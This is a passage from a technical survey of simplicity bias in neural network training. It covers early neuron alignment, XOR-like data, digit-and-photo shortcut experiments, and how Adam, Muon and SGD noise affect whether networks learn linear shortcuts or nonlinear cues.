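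Once early alignment has turned a neuron towards a local extremum of the G-function, the neuron grows exponentially at the rate |G| in that direction. Let λ be the largest value of |G| over all directions. While a neuron with growth rate λ grows from size σ to size r, a neuron with a lower rate λ′ only reaches

σ · (r/σ)^(λ′/λ)

If σ is 10⁻⁸, r is 10⁻² and λ′ is half of λ, the slower neuron ends up at 10⁻⁵, a thousand times smaller than the faster one.

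The first theorem makes this precise as σ goes to zero. Some neurons, which Tsoy and Konstantinov call prominent, gather at the directions where G has its global extrema and |G| equals λ. All other neurons become negligible relative to them. The number of these directions does not depend on the width. A width of order ln(1/δ), with a constant that depends on the data, is enough for a given extremum to attract at least one neuron with probability 1 − δ.

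The second theorem extends this description until the weights reach a constant size. If no example is close to perpendicular to any prominent direction, the prominent neurons roughly keep their directions, and the network behaves like a small network with one neuron for each of those directions.

Neither theorem guarantees that the prominent neurons can classify the data. In the opening example with x₁ = ±0.1, the prominent neurons point almost along the slab coordinate and are inactive on the negative input, so the network's output on that input stays near zero. That input then keeps pushing the slower neurons along (−1, 0), which should eventually bend the boundary. A network whose neurons point in only a few directions therefore doesn't necessarily have a straight boundary, even on linearly separable data.

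### Four directions on XOR-like data

Tsoy and Konstantinov chose data with four clusters so that they could follow training to the end. The positive examples lie near (1, 0, …, 0) and (−1, 0, …, 0), and the negative ones near (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and (0, −1, 0, …, 0). This is the XOR rule rotated by 45 degrees. Flipping the sign of the first coordinate, the second coordinate, or all the remaining coordinates together leaves the dataset unchanged. Swapping the first two coordinates turns every positive example into a negative one. Since x and −x have the same label, a linear classifier through the origin gets exactly half of the examples right.

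If each cluster is a single point, the G-function is

G(w) = (c/4) · (|w₁| − |w₂|)

Among vectors of length 1, it is largest at ±1 on the first axis and smallest at ±1 on the second. Tsoy and Konstantinov proved that these four points remain the only global extrema when the clusters have a nonzero radius below about 1/6. For tight clusters, each direction attracts about a quarter of the neurons, so a network with 20 neurons has about a 99% chance of covering all four.

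In the limit of infinite training, the network's output becomes proportional to

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = |x₁| − |x₂|

up to the slight smoothing. The boundary consists of the two diagonals, and all neurons outside the four directions have a vanishing share of the weight.

This last result depends on an unproved assumption about a network with only four neurons, one near each extremum. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that as this small network trains, its neurons converge to the four axis directions and become equally strong. Given that, they prove that a wide network with small enough starting weights does the same, using the local convergence result of Lyu and colleagues. They offer three pieces of evidence for the assumption:

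- **Accuracy.** They proved that the four-neuron network classifies every example correctly at some point, if the clusters have a radius of at most 0.01 and the neurons' initial strengths differ by at most a factor of 1,000. All output margins then exceed 4.67. With up to 74 examples, this makes the loss low enough for the theory of late training to guarantee convergence to a KKT point, but not to this particular one.
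- **Margin.** The equal-strength solution is a strict local maximum of the normalized margin. Training could still end at a different one.
- **Simulations.** In three runs with starting weights between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴, the four neurons became almost equally strong.

When each cluster is a single point, each of the four neurons is active on only one example, so the neurons never interact. A neuron with output weight a gives its example an output margin of a², which eventually grows roughly like ln t, however small the neuron was at the start. The ratios between the four neurons' strengths therefore tend to 1. It remains unproved that they still do so when the clusters have some width and the neurons can interact.

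Tsoy and Konstantinov also trained a full network of 4,096 ReLU neurons on clusters in the plane. Almost all neurons lined up with the four predicted directions, and the few exceptions had smaller weights. The same happened when the axes of the two classes were 60 degrees apart instead of 90. At 60 degrees, the neurons settled perpendicular to the clusters of the other class and 30 degrees away from those of their own, where G has its extrema.

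These results support a bias towards few directions, since the network learns a nonlinear rule using only four. They don't show which cue a network learns when two are available. Because of the swapping symmetry, every positive example has a negative counterpart with the same values on all coordinates after the second, so the coordinates the network ignores contain no information about the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar later added a competing linear shortcut to XOR data.

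### Digits joined to photos

If the prominent neurons keep outgrowing the rest, long training should make other features harder to recover. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this with an 18-layer convolutional network (ResNet-18), which is far outside the scope of their theory. As in Shah and colleagues' experiments, each image combined a digit with a photo, and the digit always matched the photo's class during training, but the photos came from all ten CIFAR-10 classes. In the test images, the digit and the photo were unrelated.

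At intervals during training, they fitted a logistic regression to predict the photo's class from the network's last-layer features for some of the test images. Its accuracy on other test images peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photos alone. Predicting the digit from the same features worked about 99% of the time.

When the regression was lightly regularized, accuracy on the photos fell by 8.13 ± 0.80 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Without regularization, accuracy did not fall, but the regression needed weights about 50 times as large. The information about the photos was therefore still present but had become very weak relative to the information about the digits.

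The network in this experiment started with weights 32 times smaller than usual. With ordinary starting weights, the drop was 6.43 ± 2.43 points. Tsoy and Konstantinov see this as a sign that training closer to the lazy regime helps preserve other features, but the difference between the two drops is smaller than the uncertainty. Mismatching the digit and the photo in 5% of the training images had a clearer effect. The late drop disappeared, although the features still favoured the digit. This fits their explanation, because the digit alone could no longer bring the training loss to zero.

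### Three points that a wide network fails to fit

On the XOR-like data, the few directions were enough to fit every example. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved that this isn't always so. They first gave a rigorous version of early alignment in which the required starting scale depends on the data but not on the width, so it also covers infinitely wide networks. They then applied it to regression with the squared loss on three points, such as these:

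| Input | Target | Prediction after training |
|---|---|---|
| −0.99 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.7 |

The targets form a 3-slab pattern, and each input's second coordinate is fixed at 1, which gives each neuron a bias. Two neurons could fit all three points, but a network of any width that starts from small weights converges to the least-squares line, which is flat here.

The failure begins with early alignment. All targets are positive, and every pair of inputs has a positive inner product (including the constant coordinate), so G has only one extremum. Every neuron with a positive output weight turns toward it, unless the neuron is inactive on all three points. The neurons that turn end up active on all three points, so together they can only compute a line.

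Once the line fits as well as it can, the remaining errors are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A neuron with a negative output weight could reduce the loss only if

0.3 · (left activation) − 0.6 · (middle activation) + 0.3 · (right activation)

were negative. It never is, because the ReLU is convex, so the middle activation is at most the average of the other two. A positive neuron active on only one outer point would help, but early alignment has left none. The network is stuck at a stationary point, even though a better solution exists.

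This doesn't mean that gradient descent can never learn a slab cue. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, studied classification of the points −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1. Their network computes

f(x) = ReLU(wx + b) + ReLU(−wx + b) + g

If |w| exceeds |b| at the start and the step size is less than |w|/2, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to 2|x| − 1, with boundary points at ±½. Up to scale, this is also the function with the largest normalized margin for the slab cue alone. If b is at most −|w|, both neurons are inactive on all three points, and the network can never do better than a constant output. The network's design makes the task easier because it includes a pair of opposite neurons that training would otherwise have to find.

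### A sample size above which the network stops fitting noise

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, showed that the same mechanism can improve predictions. Their targets are a linear function of the input plus independent noise:

y = β·x + noise

A sufficiently wide bias-free network can fit such data exactly, noise included, as long as no two inputs are multiples of each other. The theorem concerns gradient flow on the squared loss, under these conditions:

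- The input distribution is symmetric and has light tails, and its covariance matrix is close to the identity.
- No input is nearly perpendicular to β. This is the most restrictive condition.
- The starting weights are at most of order 1/d, and each output weight starts at least twice as large as the neuron's hidden weights.
- The number of examples n is at least of order d³·ln(d).

With a probability that approaches 1 as the number of examples and the width grow, the network converges to

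f(x) = ReLU(β₊·x) − ReLU(−β₋·x)

Here β₊ is the ordinary least-squares solution on the examples with β·x ≥ 0, and β₋ is the solution on the rest. Both are close to β, so the network is almost linear. It does not fit the noise, no matter how wide it is or how long it trains.

The number of examples determines how many directions neurons can settle in. With n perpendicular inputs, the number of directions is on the order of 2ⁿ, so the neurons stay diverse. Town and colleagues confirmed that a width of order ln(n) is typically enough to fit every example in such data. As n grows in a fixed dimension d, the gradient of G approaches its average over the data distribution, with an error of order √(d·ln(n)/n) in all directions at once. For symmetric inputs and a linear target, the averaged G-function is linear, so neurons can settle in only two directions.

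After alignment, neurons with positive output weights are active on exactly the examples with β·x ≥ 0, and the other neurons are active on the remaining examples. As on orthogonally separable data, these activation patterns never change again, so each group of neurons converges to the linear fit for its own examples. As in the three-point example, no neurons are left to fit the remaining errors. Not fitting them helps on new data here because they are pure noise, whereas in the three-point example they were a pattern that the network should have learned.

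Experiments showed a similar threshold without the restrictive conditions. Boursier and Flammarion used SGD to train a network of 10,000 neurons on Gaussian inputs in five dimensions. The network fitted the noise only when it had fewer than about 3,000 training examples. With more, its test loss came close to the noise level. The share of neurons closely aligned with the least-squares direction rose from 31% at 500 examples to 91% at 5,000.

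In ten dimensions, the network no longer fit the noise exactly once it had around 10,000 examples, but it came close to the least-squares solution only at around 80,000. These sample sizes are about 3 and 27 times the threshold in five dimensions, while the predicted growth, d³·ln(d), increases by a factor of about 11 from five dimensions to ten. The experiments therefore support the prediction only loosely.

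Another possible explanation is that exact fits are unstable when gradient descent takes large steps, as Qiao and colleagues had argued for one-dimensional data. Boursier and Flammarion checked this by continuing a run on 8,000 examples while lowering the learning rate almost to zero. The training loss fell only from 0.082 to just above 0.0815, which suggests that the network was at a stationary point.

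The threshold may help explain why networks memorized the exceptions to the linear rule in noisy LMS-7, since these exceptions resemble noise around a linear fit. In 50 dimensions, d³·ln(d) is about 490,000, far more than the 40,000 training examples. The comparison is rough, since that experiment used classification and biases. But if the same mechanism applies, more data would stop the memorization but might not make the network learn a slab.

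The solution above the threshold can also be nonlinear. When the targets came from a network of five ReLU neurons plus noise, the trained network again stopped fitting the noise once it had enough examples, and its test loss approached the noise level, though more gradually than with a linear target. Boursier and Flammarion also repeated the linear experiment with GELU, a smooth activation. In theory, an infinitely wide network with a smooth activation would fit the noise, but a network with 10,000 neurons did not, even with 500 examples. Training with Adam instead of SGD made little difference.

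## 2025–2026: Other optimizers and the use of the nonlinear cue

Gradient descent, SGD and gradient flow all change each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the network initially learns the cue with the larger gradient faster. Adam, a standard optimizer for large networks, removes much of this proportionality. Vasudeva and colleagues showed that a two-layer network can learn a nonlinear cue with Adam that it does not learn with gradient descent on the same data. Whether the network learns the cue therefore depends at least partly on the training rule.

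### Equal steps for unequal gradients

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second, times the step size. On the first step, both averages come from a single gradient, so the ratio is +1 or −1, however small the gradient is. Without the running averages, the ratio is +1 or −1 on every step, and Adam becomes signGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient.

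At the start of training on LSN in 2,500 dimensions, the pushes on a typical neuron were 0.5 for the linear coordinate and 0.004 for the slab coordinate. Gradient descent with step size 1 changes the two weights by 0.5 and 0.004, so the neuron moves in a direction within half a degree of the linear axis. SignGD with step size 0.1 changes both weights by 0.1, so the neuron moves at 45 degrees to that axis and the linear cue loses its 125-fold advantage.

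The linear cue partly regains its advantage if the gradients are noisy. With batches of 50 examples, the sampling error of each push is about 0.07, which increases Adam's average of squared gradients. Adam divides the linear push by about 0.505 and the slab push by about 0.071, so the average moves are 0.99 and 0.057 times the step size. This puts the linear cue ahead again, by a factor of about 18. It probably explains why Vasudeva and colleagues found a less bent boundary with batches of 50 than with full-batch Adam, though still more bent than with SGD.

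### Gaussian clusters instead of slabs

Their data consist of one negative cluster and two positive ones, with equally many examples in each class. The cluster centres are

(−μ₃, 0) for the negative class and (μ₁, μ) and (μ₁, −μ) for the positive class

and any further coordinates are noise. If both cue coordinates have standard deviation σ, the best boundary passes through the origin when μ₁ = (μ/2)(ω − 1/ω) and μ₃ = (μ/2)(ω + 1/ω). The parameter ω sets how widely x₁ separates the classes. For μ = 1 and ω = 2, the centres are (−1.25, 0) and (0.75, ±1), which is the opening example moved a quarter of a unit to the left.

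The theorems concern bias-free ReLU networks in two dimensions, with infinite data and fixed output weights of +1 or −1. The loss is minus the output margin, so its steepness is always 1 and each neuron follows the G-function throughout training. Under these conditions, gradient flow turns every neuron towards (1, 0) or (−1, 0), depending on the sign of its output weight. SignGD turns neurons with negative output weights towards (−1, 0), but turns some of those with positive output weights towards (1, 1) and the others towards (1, −1).

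| Training rule | Boundary | Distance to the nearest centre (μ = 1, ω = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | x₁ = 0 | 0.75 |
| SignGD | 3x₁ + \|x₂\| = 0 | 1.03 |
| Best boundary for tight clusters | 2x₁ + \|x₂\| = 0 | 1.12 |

Gradient flow and signGD start from the same gradient. As on LSN, the slab push on a neuron with a positive output weight reinforces its current slab weight, but the push can be tiny. With ω = 2 and μ/σ = 3, a neuron one degree from the linear axis gets a slab push about 1/400 the size of its linear push. Under gradient flow, the slab weight therefore falls further behind the linear weight, while signGD moves it a full step every time. For a neuron with a negative output weight, the slab push opposes the current slab weight, so signGD overshoots on every step and the neuron zigzags around (−1, 0).

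#### Where the theorems apply

The theorem on gradient flow requires ω ≥ 2 and μ/σ ≥ 0.8, but should also set an upper limit on μ/σ, because its proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction. For ω = 2, the gradient formula gives neurons an additional resting direction near each positive cluster once μ/σ exceeds about 5.5. The paper's result for clusters of zero width agrees with this correction. At ω = 2, about 15% of all neurons settle on the slab directions under gradient descent, compared with 30% under signGD or Adam. Gradient descent's boundary is slightly bent, at about 18x₁ + |x₂| = 0, while signGD's is about 4.4x₁ + |x₂| = 0. This result holds only for ω below 2.41, where the data are not orthogonally separable.

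The signGD theorem requires μ/σ between 0.8 and 1.5, where the clusters overlap heavily. At ω = 2, the boundary x₁ = 0 misclassifies between 8% and 22% of examples in this range. Another theorem shows that signGD's boundary has a lower test error than x₁ = 0, but for clusters of equal width it requires μ/σ to be at least 0.8ω, which is 1.6 at ω = 2, so no dataset meets the conditions of both theorems. This gap is probably only a limitation of the proofs, since at ω = 2 the gradients keep the same signs when μ/σ is above 1.5.

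Vasudeva and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions of infinite data and a linear loss are far from practice. The theory of late training does not determine which boundary the network learns. As they point out, if discs replace the Gaussian clusters, the straight and the bent boundary are both KKT points, for both the margin associated with gradient descent and the one associated with signGD.

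### How much Adam gains

With 5,000 examples, 1,000 neurons and the logistic loss, Adam still found a bent boundary and gradient descent a straight one. Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher. This small difference is close to the largest possible, because the positions of the clusters imply an error of about 0.61% for the boundary x₁ = 0 and about 0.29% for the best boundary. A straight line shifted to the midpoint between the classes would have an error of 0.38%, so a network with biases could get about two-thirds of the gain without using the slab coordinate. Adam's gain was 0.20 points in 20 dimensions and up to 0.62 points in 100 dimensions with very weak noise coordinates.

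The differences were larger on data with a shortcut that stops working:

| Data | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch | Accuracy with the colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digits joined to photos, 95% agreement | Worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Same, last layer retrained | Worst-group accuracy | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Digits joined to photos, 99% agreement | Worst-group accuracy | 0.0% | 0.2% |
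| Same, last layer retrained | Worst-group accuracy | 60.4% | 71.4% |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the shortcut) | Worst-group accuracy | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Worst-group accuracy | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Worst-group accuracy | 43.7% | 69.6% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and shortcut. Only the first row is for a two-layer network. In that experiment, a linear classifier agreed with 95.5% of the SGD network's predictions and 84% of the Adam network's, so Adam again produced the less linear boundary. Even the SGD network did not depend on the patch alone, because its accuracy would then have fallen to zero when the colours were swapped.

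The digit-and-photo networks had 18 layers, and the photo always gave the right label. Adam made the photo easier to recover from the last layer, but the network still based its predictions on the digit for most images where the two disagreed. The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, SGD also had a much lower average accuracy (73.0% against 83.7%), so it may have trained that model poorly.

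Another experiment used a small network with more than one hidden layer and a rule of degree eight in eight coordinates. A single shortcut coordinate agreed with the rule 90% of the time. SGD reached 89.6% test accuracy and Adam 97.9%. Both learned the shortcut early, but SGD kept it while Adam later replaced much of it with the full rule.

### Why Adam did not help on the slab data

Shah and colleagues had found that networks with two hidden layers relied only on the linear cue, whether trained with SGD or Adam. Their data differ from the Gaussian clusters in several ways that could explain this result.

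It may matter most that Shah and colleagues rotated their data at random. Adam rescales each input coordinate separately, so it can help the network learn the slab cue only if the two cues lie on different coordinates. Suppose a 45-degree rotation puts the linear cue along (1, 1) and the slab cue along (1, −1). The linear push of 0.5 and the slab push of 0.004 then combine to give 0.356 on one coordinate and 0.351 on the other. SignGD takes equal steps on both, so the neuron moves exactly along the linear cue and not at all along the slab cue. After a random rotation in many dimensions, the linear part of a signGD step is again about 125 times the slab part on average. By contrast, the Gaussian clusters lie along the axes, and the coloured patch has its own pixels. Training with Adam on rotated Gaussian clusters would test this explanation directly.

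The slab cues were also much weaker, and on LMS-5 the initial slab push was smaller than its sampling error. Adam enlarges small gradients whether they come from a cue or from chance, so it would mostly have enlarged the sampling error.

Finally, the linear cue classified every example correctly in most of the slab experiments, while the Gaussian clusters overlap, leaving errors that the second coordinate can correct. The digit-and-photo results suggest that this difference matters, because Adam's advantage in worst-group accuracy almost vanished when the digit's agreement with the label rose from 95% to 99%. The agreement was 100% in the original version by Shah and colleagues.

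### Muon: equal speed for all directions

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats the gradient G of each weight matrix as a whole. The singular value decomposition G = USVᵀ splits G into perpendicular directions, with their strengths on the diagonal of S. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction a strength of about 1. Unlike Adam's rescaling, this does not depend on how the cues line up with the input coordinates, so Muon should strengthen a weak gradient toward the slab cue even on rotated data. However, it would also strengthen directions that contain only noise.

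*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) tested the effect on a simple and a complex cue. They added one bright pixel, whose position gave the label, to each image of a handwritten digit and trained a small convolutional network. The pixel is a linear cue, and the digit and the pixel each fully predict the label. They then tested the network on digits with the pixel of another class to see which cue it used.

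At the default brightness, the network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than the one trained with Muon. By the end of training, the SGD network still mostly followed the digit, while the Muon network followed the pixel. Adam also did worse than SGD at this brightness. With a brighter pixel, the order reversed, and Muon kept more of its accuracy than SGD on digits without the pixel. The pattern was similar when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.

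SGD's preference therefore depends on a cue's strength as well as its simplicity. The faint pixel resembles the narrow linear cue in the earlier calculations, where neurons turned towards the slab when x₁ was ±0.1. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns the singular directions of the data one after another, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed. An optimizer that learns weak cues as fast as strong ones helps the nonlinear cue only when that cue is the weaker one.

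Learning everything at once can also make a network generalize worse. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer (a network built on attention) to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With SGD, the network handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the step of 2, but with Muon it did not, apparently because it had learned the different steps separately. They found the same failure with simplified Muon in a linear network that had to map seven kinds of input to seven kinds of output after seeing only some of the pairs. However, SGD no longer succeeded on the circle task when they changed the loss to cross-entropy or added standard transformer components.

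### Noise in SGD

SGD behaves differently from full-batch gradient descent. In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) proved that when SGD shuffles the data and takes small but finite steps, its average path stays close to gradient flow on a modified loss, which adds a penalty on the size of the gradients of individual batches. For small batches, the penalty is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size.

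This penalty could discourage reliance on an imperfect shortcut. A network that relies on one has a steep loss on the examples where the shortcut is wrong, so batches with many such examples have large gradients. Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, found that larger steps and smaller batches reduce reliance on shortcuts. Full-batch gradient descent did not reduce it and sometimes increased it. They proved the effect only for linear models, which cannot represent a slab or XOR rule. The evidence for deep networks is experimental.

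In related experiments, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) also found that large steps make networks more robust to shortcuts. The supplement, *Large Learning Rates* (2025), attributes an important part of this to confident errors on examples that contradict the shortcut. If that is right, the effect needs such examples in the training set, and there are none when the linear cue is fully predictive.

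Noise was also not enough in Shah and colleagues' hyperparameter search on noisy LMS-7, even though the linear cue makes errors there. The benefit may also require several passes over the same data. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2024) reports that on image and language data, small batches do not change which solution SGD prefers when each example appears only once. The LSN theorem and the analysis by LaBonte and Muthukumar both assume new examples in every batch.

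### Recovering the photo by blocking weight directions

Another approach keeps gradient descent but restricts how it can change the weights. Yunis got a network to use the photo in the digit-and-photo images by using projected gradient descent to block weight directions from earlier rounds of training. OrthoP removes input directions instead.

To check what the networks had learned, Yunis predicted the photo's class from the middle layers of five networks at a time. The predictions were substantially less accurate for networks from early rounds than for networks from late rounds. Networks with the same architecture and data could therefore learn the photo's class, but ordinary training extracted less information about the photo.

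The method has not yet worked on harder problems. In a later test on data from a different distribution, combining networks from the successive rounds worked no better than combining networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Blocking weight directions forces a network to find a different solution, but on more complex data that solution may still use much the same information.

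## 2026: A linear shortcut against an XOR rule

In most of the theorems above, the linear cue classifies every training example correctly. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a linear cue that misclassifies some examples, alongside an XOR rule that classifies them all correctly.

Each input has d coordinates, all equal to +1 or −1, and the label is y = −x₁x₂. Coordinate x₃ is the shortcut. It equals the label with probability 1 − λ, where λ is below ½, so a smaller λ means a stronger shortcut. The other d − 3 coordinates are random signs independent of the label. The majority group consists of the inputs with x₃ = y, and the minority group consists of those with x₃ = −y. A classifier that predicts the label from x₃ alone gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong.

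Two earlier papers studied parts of this competition. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proved that a shortcut's early contribution to the output grows in proportion to its correlation with the label, so the outputs soon separate majority from minority examples. Both cues in its model are linear, and the proof relies on Hu and colleagues' result that the network behaves almost linearly early in training. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied Boolean rules, including XOR, and showed that a fully learned shortcut multiplies the gradient towards the correct rule by 4λ(1 − λ). That analysis assumes the shortcut has already been learned, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar follow training from random starting weights.

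### Learning XOR without a shortcut

The baseline is training on the same labels when x₃ is random too. The network has no biases, and both layers train on the logistic loss. Glasgow (2024), in *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that online SGD then learns XOR from about d examples, up to powers of ln d. Kernel methods, and therefore networks in the lazy regime, need on the order of d². The network's test loss falls below an inverse power of ln d within C·ln(d)/η steps, where η is the step size and C is a constant.

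The proof tracks the weights of each neuron along the direction in which it should grow. Inputs with (x₁, x₂) = (1, −1) or (−1, 1) have a positive label, so a neuron with a positive output weight should point along (1, −1) or its opposite. A neuron with a negative output weight should point along (1, 1) or its opposite. Let u be the length of a neuron's weights along its XOR direction, and σ the length of its noise weights.

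As with the slab cue in LSN, the contributions of the two opposite inputs cancel unless x₁ and x₂ determine whether the neuron is active:

push on u = |a| · (√2/4) · P( |noise part of w·x| ≤ √2·u ) ≈ 0.40 · |a| · u/σ

The output weight a starts at the same size as the hidden weights, so |a| is close to σ and u grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.40η per step.

Each neuron's hidden weight vector starts with length θ, so a typical u starts at only about θ/√d. It has to grow by a factor of √d to match the noise, which takes about 1.25·ln(d)/η steps, or roughly 200 steps when d = 2,500 and η = 0.05.

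Glasgow shows that, after this stage, at least a tenth of the neurons point strongly towards each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂. Tsoy and Konstantinov found similar clusters in the same directions in the small-initialization limit. In Glasgow's proof, the hidden and output weights of these neurons then reinforce each other, so the neurons outgrow the rest, and SGD balances the output margins of the four combinations. Glasgow notes that this part of the proof would fail if only the hidden layer were trained, because the other neurons might keep up.

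### What the theorem states

LaBonte and Muthukumar use the same network and training method, with p neurons whose outputs the network averages. Each neuron starts with hidden weights of length θ in a random direction and an output weight of θ or −θ. As d grows, the theorem requires the following:

- The shortcut's error rate λ is far below 1/ln d.
- The starting size θ is far below (ln d)^(−5C), where C is a constant of the proof above 3, but above an inverse power of d.
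- Each batch contains many more than d·(ln d)⁶/θ² new examples.
- The step size η is far below (ln d)^(−3), but above an inverse power of d.
- The number of neurons is far above (ln d)⁵ and at most a power of d.

Training then runs for a number of steps of order

(1/η) · [ ln d / ln ln d + ln(1/θ) ]

At the end, with high probability, the network predicts the sign of x₃ on almost every input. Its accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, so the two accuracies tend to 1 and 0 as d grows.

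The condition on λ is the most restrictive of the conditions on the data. In 2,500 dimensions, 1/ln d is 0.13, so the shortcut would have to be right much more often than 87% of the time. The conditions on the starting weights and batch size are even further from practice. Taken literally at this dimension, they require θ below 10⁻¹³ and batches of more than 10³⁵ examples. As with the LSN theorem, the growth equations in the proof are better evidence about ordinary networks than the theorem itself.

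LaBonte and Muthukumar say the result shows that the shortcut still dominates after as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR alone. This is right up to powers of ln d, but the start and end of training also differ only by powers of ln d. The claim is weaker when training is measured in steps. Learning XOR alone takes on the order of ln(d)/η steps. If the starting weights are as large as Glasgow's, an inverse power of ln d, the theorem covers only about ln(d)/(η·ln ln d) steps, which is slightly too few. If θ is instead an inverse power of d, the two step counts have the same order, but the batch size must then exceed d by a factor that is itself a power of d. The behaviour of the XOR weights during training is stronger evidence that the shortcut delays XOR.

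### Early training: a head start of order √d

While the output is close to zero, every example has the same steepness. (LaBonte and Muthukumar use twice the logistic loss, so this steepness is 1.) A typical neuron is active on half of the examples, and y·x₃ averages 1 − 2λ, so the push on the shortcut weight w₃ is

a · (½ − λ)

This push has the sign of the output weight. If w₃ starts with the opposite sign, it shrinks to zero and then grows with the same sign as the output weight. This sign alignment takes at most on the order of √(ln d)/(η√d) steps. With d = 100, θ = 0.01, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a typical w₃ starts at about 0.001 in size and moves by 0.0002 per step, so a neuron with the wrong sign needs about five steps.

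After that, the shortcut and XOR weights follow these recurrences:

change in |w₃| ≈ η · (½ − λ) · (|w₃| + θ)

change in u ≤ constant · η · ( u + θ·(ln d)^C/√d )

Both weights can grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start because its growth also includes a term proportional to θ. The corresponding term for XOR is smaller by a factor of √d, up to logarithms. In the first few steps, the exact gradients are (½ − λ)·θ for the shortcut and about 0.40·θ/√d for a typical XOR weight. At λ = 0.1, the shortcut's gradient is 10 times the XOR gradient in 100 dimensions and 50 times in 2,500 dimensions.

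(The first recurrence treats |a| as |w₃| + θ, with a vanishing error. The length of the hidden weights is really √(w₃² + θ²), which can be smaller by a factor of up to √2. This changes the number of steps by a constant factor and doesn't affect the conclusion.)

Within O(ln ln(d)/η) steps, w₃ becomes larger than the neuron's other weights combined by a factor that is a power of ln d. The sign of x₃ then determines which neurons are active, and the network's prediction depends only on x₃. This part of the proof works for any fixed λ below ½, not just very small ones.

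LaBonte and Muthukumar describe XOR growth in this phase as slow but not yet suppressed. That is a property of their upper bound, which ignores the effect of w₃ on the gates. The exact gradient already shows some suppression. Once w₃ is larger than the noise, x₁ and x₂ rarely determine whether a neuron is active, and the push on u becomes

|a| · h(w₃/σ) · u/σ

where h is the normal density. Dividing by the push on w₃, as in the LSN calculation, gives the total growth of u over the phase, which is a factor of e^(1/(1 − 2λ)). At λ = 0.1 this is only 3.5.

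The next table follows a typical neuron with d = 100, θ = 0.01, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.1. The numbers come from the average gradients and exclude sampling error.

| Steps | Shortcut weight | XOR weight | XOR weight if x₃ is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | close to 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 50 | 0.012 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.0035 | 0.0076 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0.0035 | 0.054 |

The shortcut has almost no effect on XOR learning in the first 50 steps. After that, the XOR weight stops growing, although the network's output is still small and the loss has barely fallen.

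The growth factor is much larger for weak shortcuts. At λ = 0.4 it is about 150, more than the factor of √d that a typical XOR weight needs to catch up with the noise in 100 or 2,500 dimensions. The growth factor reaches √d at λ ≈ 0.28 in 100 dimensions and 0.37 in 2,500, and this threshold approaches ½ as d grows. Above the threshold, XOR can take hold before the shortcut controls the gates.

### Later training: large margins on the majority

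Once the shortcut dominates, almost all majority examples have nearly the same output margin, Q, and almost all minority examples have the margin −Q. Here Q is half the average of w₃² over all neurons. The loss is no longer equally steep for both groups. With ψ(Q) = 1/(1 + e^(−Q)), the steepness is 2·(1 − ψ(Q)) on majority examples, which push w₃ up, and 2·ψ(Q) on minority examples, which push it down. Each neuron is active on half of the data, so the net change is

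change in |w₃| ≈ η · |w₃| · [ (1 − λ)·(1 − ψ(Q)) − λ·ψ(Q) ] = η · |w₃| · (1 − λ − ψ(Q))

For small Q, the last factor is ½ − λ, as before. As Q grows, the majority examples lose influence roughly like e^(−Q), and the growth of w₃ slows down. It would stop at

Q = ln( (1 − λ)/λ )

which is 2.2 for λ = 0.1 and 4.6 for λ = 0.01. At this point the output equals the log-odds of the label given x₃, so the network makes the best possible use of the shortcut.

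The theorem requires λ to be far below 1/ln d so that w₃ keeps growing for as long as the proof follows training. That growth continues only while the majority's push exceeds the minority's, which requires λ to be smaller than e^(−Q). The proof follows training until Q is of order ln ln d, when e^(−Q) has fallen to about 1/ln d.

The bound for the XOR weights now contains the same exponential:

change in u ≤ constant · η · [ e^(−cQ) · (largest w₃²) · u + θ/(√d·ln d) ]

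with a constant c below 1. The factor e^(−cQ)·w₃² looks as if it could become large before the exponential takes over. But w₃² itself grows at about the rate η·e^(−cQ)·w₃², so the sum of these factors over the phase is at most of the order of the final w₃², or ln ln d. The XOR weights therefore grow by no more than a power of ln d, which is far too little to make up for their small start of θ/√d.

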